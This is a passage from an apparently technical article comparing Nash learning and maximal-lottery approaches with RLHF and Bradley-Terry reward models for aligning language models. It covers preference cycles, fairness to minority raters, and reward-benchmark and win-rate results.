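Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. A policy that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons with a policy that always writes C. If a policy instead writes each response a third of the time, no rival can beat it on average. Against a rival that always writes A, it ties when it writes A, wins a third of the time when it writes B and wins two thirds of the time when it writes C. Counting a tie as half a win, that averages to one half. The average is the same against a rival that always writes B or always writes C.

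Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, this solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn analysed in 1984. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) matches Nash learning to this rule, just as ordinary RLHF matches the Borda count. The rule handles copies well. If we add a copy of C to the cycle, A and B still each appear a third of the time, and C and its copy share the remaining third. The Borda count would now put B first, because B beats both versions of C.

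To find the solution, Munos and colleagues have the policy and a rival each write a response. The policy's reward is the preference model's probability that its response is preferred. A policy that trains only against its current self can cycle without settling, so their rival is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. For an idealised version of this method, they prove that the policy's distance from the solution of the game with a drift penalty shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

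At each step, every response still gets a single number, its chance of beating the rival. Unlike a fixed score, that number changes as the policy changes. In the example from the table, suppose for simplicity that the policy trains against itself and starts by writing A, B and C equally often. B then has a 60% chance of beating the policy's responses and A has 57%, so B's share grows the most. C usually loses, so it becomes rarer. Once C makes up less than a quarter of the responses, A does better than B, and the policy eventually writes only A, whereas RLHF with fixed Bradley-Terry scores would keep favoring B.

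### Win rates ignore large differences

Nash learning can produce a different policy than optimising a score, even if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) explains that maximising the probability of winning is not the same as maximising the average score.

Suppose two chatbots answer five prompts. The first scores 1 point higher on four of them, and the second scores 7 points higher on the last, which is about chest pain. The first chatbot wins 58% of comparisons, but the second's average score is 0.6 points higher. A win rate counts each prompt as at most one win, however much is at stake.

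Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning agree when a developer can optimize the response to each prompt separately and the drift penalty is negligible. The two methods agree because the highest-scoring response to a prompt also wins a majority against every other response. In practice, one network answers every prompt, and improving some answers can make others worse.

Playing the game for log-odds instead of probabilities can also remove the conflict. The second chatbot then gains 7 for its win and loses 1 on each of the other prompts, as it would with scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* uses log-odds this way in its training method, general preference optimisation. But log-odds still come from choices, so they measure how reliably people prefer a response, not how much it matters to them.

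### Is a random choice fair?

In a symmetric cycle, randomising seems fair because nothing distinguishes the three responses. If a policy always writes A, the same one of the three raters whose rankings formed the Condorcet cycle always gets her last choice. Randomising instead gives each rater her first, second and last choices equally often, though it doesn't satisfy more people on any one occasion.

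*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compared RLHF with training based on maximal lotteries in a simulation with cyclic preferences over three colours. Training based on maximal lotteries produced each colour about 33% of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. The scores in such a cycle are equal, so small errors determine which colour wins. If the scores were exactly equal, RLHF with a drift penalty would keep the starting model's proportions.

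The case for randomising is weaker when the cycle is uneven. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 80% to 20%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. A model following the Nash solution would produce C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, even though A and C are each the first choice of 40% of raters.

| Policy | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
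|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40% | 20% |
| Nash solution | 36% | 36% |

The Nash solution is worse on both counts. Its advantage is that no other policy can beat it in a vote, whereas a policy that always writes C would beat one that always writes A. That advantage matters in an election, but a chatbot's user sees one response and does not vote between policies.

Randomising also ignores information the chatbot could collect about its users. With each user's ranking, the chatbot could give everyone their first choice. Random answers are also harder to defend on some subjects. Two users who ask for a poem can reasonably get different styles, but two users with the same chest pain should get the same medical advice.

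### When minority preferences survive

Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, if no pair is tied and the drift penalty is negligible, the resulting policy uses more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is a winner, the policy always writes it, however narrow its majorities. In their earlier example, where one response narrowly beats each of three others that form a cycle, the policy never writes those three.

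They then show that a Condorcet winner becomes increasingly unlikely as the number of responses grows. Like their result on majority cycles, this assumes a fixed number of raters, so it describes majorities in a small panel. When the choice shares of a whole population fit the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner, and Nash learning produces only that response. Most real elections also have a Condorcet winner, so on many questions Nash learning would also leave a minority without the response it prefers.

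Even when no response beats all the others, the solution can exclude a response with wide support. In another example from Liu and colleagues, A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats one of the others with a two-thirds majority. Two thirds of raters also prefer a fourth response, D, to A, but D loses to both B and C by the same margin. The solution produces A, B and C a third of the time each and never produces D.

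Developers who want a policy to reflect how many people hold each preference need a different objective. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that, in games where the payoff is a function of the choice probabilities, no smooth function can make the policy match people's preferences exactly. The guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first still holds under many changes to the payoff. However, a broader version of that guarantee requires the preference model to give consistent answers when the two responses swap places, and several models in use don't ensure this.

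*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes policies that reflect the size of each group, but these proportional policies can satisfy fewer users overall. If 60% of users want a dog poem and 40% want a cat poem, a chatbot that always writes about dogs satisfies 60% of users. One that writes about dogs 60% of the time and cats 40% of the time satisfies only 52%, because it often gives users the poem they didn't want. Minorities gain from a proportional policy mainly when users can ask again or choose among several answers.

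### Accuracy on reward benchmarks

Comparisons between preference models and Bradley-Terry reward models are fairest when both use the same base model and data. Munos and colleagues found that their preference model matched human ratings on about 78% of held-out pairs of summaries, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

The original results for the General Preference Model looked much stronger. The researchers trained it and a Bradley-Terry model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested both on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model alongside their own. They also used RewardBench 2, a harder test in which most tasks require choosing the best of four responses. The ranges in the table cover different vector lengths.

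| Base model and test | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Score plus cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench, original | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% | – |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench, retrained | 79.8% | 80.8–81.0% | 81.8–82.2% |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench, original | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% | – |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench, retrained | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.8–92.0% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% | 57.1–57.6% |
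| Llama 8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% | 70.7–71.0% |

With two numbers per response, the General Preference Model's lead on Gemma fell from 5.5 points to 1.2, mostly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model scored almost 5 points higher than the original. On RewardBench 2, the lead nearly disappeared. The weak original baseline therefore seems to explain much of the 5.5-point lead.

The model with both parts leads slightly in every test, but changes to its design matter about as much as the cyclic part does. On Gemma, removing the prompt-dependent multiplier lowered the model's RewardBench 2 accuracy by 1.1 points, almost its whole lead over the best General Preference Model. On Llama with longer vectors, removing it raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues also emphasise their best models' lead of one percentage point on the part of the test with several equally good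 answers. Scores on that part move in steps of about one point, so the lead probably comes from a single prompt.

### Results after training

A better preference model is useful only if it trains better policies. Munos and colleagues trained twelve policies with their preference model and compared each with an RLHF policy, using a much larger language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best of the twelve to the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Only five of the twelve won more than half their comparisons, and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues write that the experiment was meant to show how the method works, not that it is superior.

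The tests in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several responses per prompt, and training favoured those that did best against the others. Self-play preference optimisation used the responses' win probabilities, while general preference optimisation used their log-odds. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policy's responses with its own. The table shows win rates after the third round, raw and adjusted for length, because GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour longer answers.

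| Size of preference model and training payoff | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, General Preference Model | Adjusted, Bradley-Terry | Adjusted, General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, probabilities | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, log-odds | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, probabilities | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, log-odds | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The General Preference Model wins every raw comparison but loses all of them once the results are adjusted for length. Its policies wrote responses that were 17–65% longer, so its apparent advantage may come largely from length.

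Huang and colleagues ran similar tests with shorter responses and used GPT-4o mini to judge the length-adjusted results. They also tried a schedule that emphasises the score in early rounds and gradually adds the cyclic part.

| Test and preference model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Score plus cyclic part | The same, with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted win rate, Gemma 2B | 40.1% | 40.3% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
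| Length-adjusted win rate, Llama 8B | 40.6% | 41.1% | 40.6% | 41.9% |
| Arena-Hard, Gemma 2B | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.6% | 46.8% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | 43.7% | 41.2% | 44.6% | 44.7% |

The combined model helped clearly when built on Gemma but very little when built on Llama. The best policies also came from the Gemma models, which are far less accurate on RewardBench, so benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well a preference model trains a policy. All these results rely on language models as judges. In a check on 500 pairs, GPT-4o mini agreed with one human evaluator 88% of the time.

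### Where do the gains come from?

Cycles in human preferences probably don't explain the gains on RewardBench. Each test item compares two responses, and a single score can always put two responses in the right order. Most RewardBench 2 items have one good answer among four, and a score can also rank that answer first. The gains may instead come from the extra numbers making a good ranking easier to learn, or from limits on the size of each preference making training more stable.

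The schedule that worked best also gives the cyclic part little weight. In the first round, it doubles the score's weight and leaves the cyclic part out. By the third and last round, the score has 1.58 times its normal weight and the cyclic part has 0.42 times. With Llama, reversing the schedule so that the cyclic part came first lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 41.9% to 38.7%, below the 40.6% for constant weights. If real cycles were driving the improvement, the cyclic part would probably be more useful than this. Some of the benefit may come from strengthening the score early on, which a developer could also do with a Bradley-Terry model.

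Seeing both responses at once may explain the two-point gain on summaries, where the model can check one summary directly against the other. But it also makes model judges more sensitive to style, which can introduce errors. It can't explain the General Preference Model's results, because that model computes each response's vector separately.

Nash learning has another possible advantage that has nothing to do with cycles. With a drift penalty of weight $\tau$, the solution multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by

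$$\exp\left(\frac{P(A \succ \pi^*) - P(B \succ \pi^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

If A beats the policy's usual responses 99.9% of the time and B beats them 99% of the time, the ratio rises by less than 1% with $\tau = 1$, whereas with Bradley-Terry scores it would rise tenfold. Like the transformed scores, Nash learning therefore gives less weight to improving responses that are already excellent.

Comparison models clearly outperform scoring models only on tests built to contain cycles. On four such datasets, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices and the Bradley-Terry model 50–63%. The Bradley-Terry model could have reached at most 67%, because a strict order can match only two of the three choices in a cycle, though *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* likens its results to random guessing. Because these cycles came from switching criteria between pairs, a reward model given the criterion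 for each pair could have predicted every choice with ordinary scores.

Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats the other three. Models first learned to recognise the winner, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle, but the General Preference Model with two numbers per response never did, as expected from its geometry. These experiments confirm that the models can represent cycles, but they don't show that this ability is useful.

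Some developers already use pairwise judgements without giving up scores, as Nvidia does with its judge for Nemotron 3 Nano.
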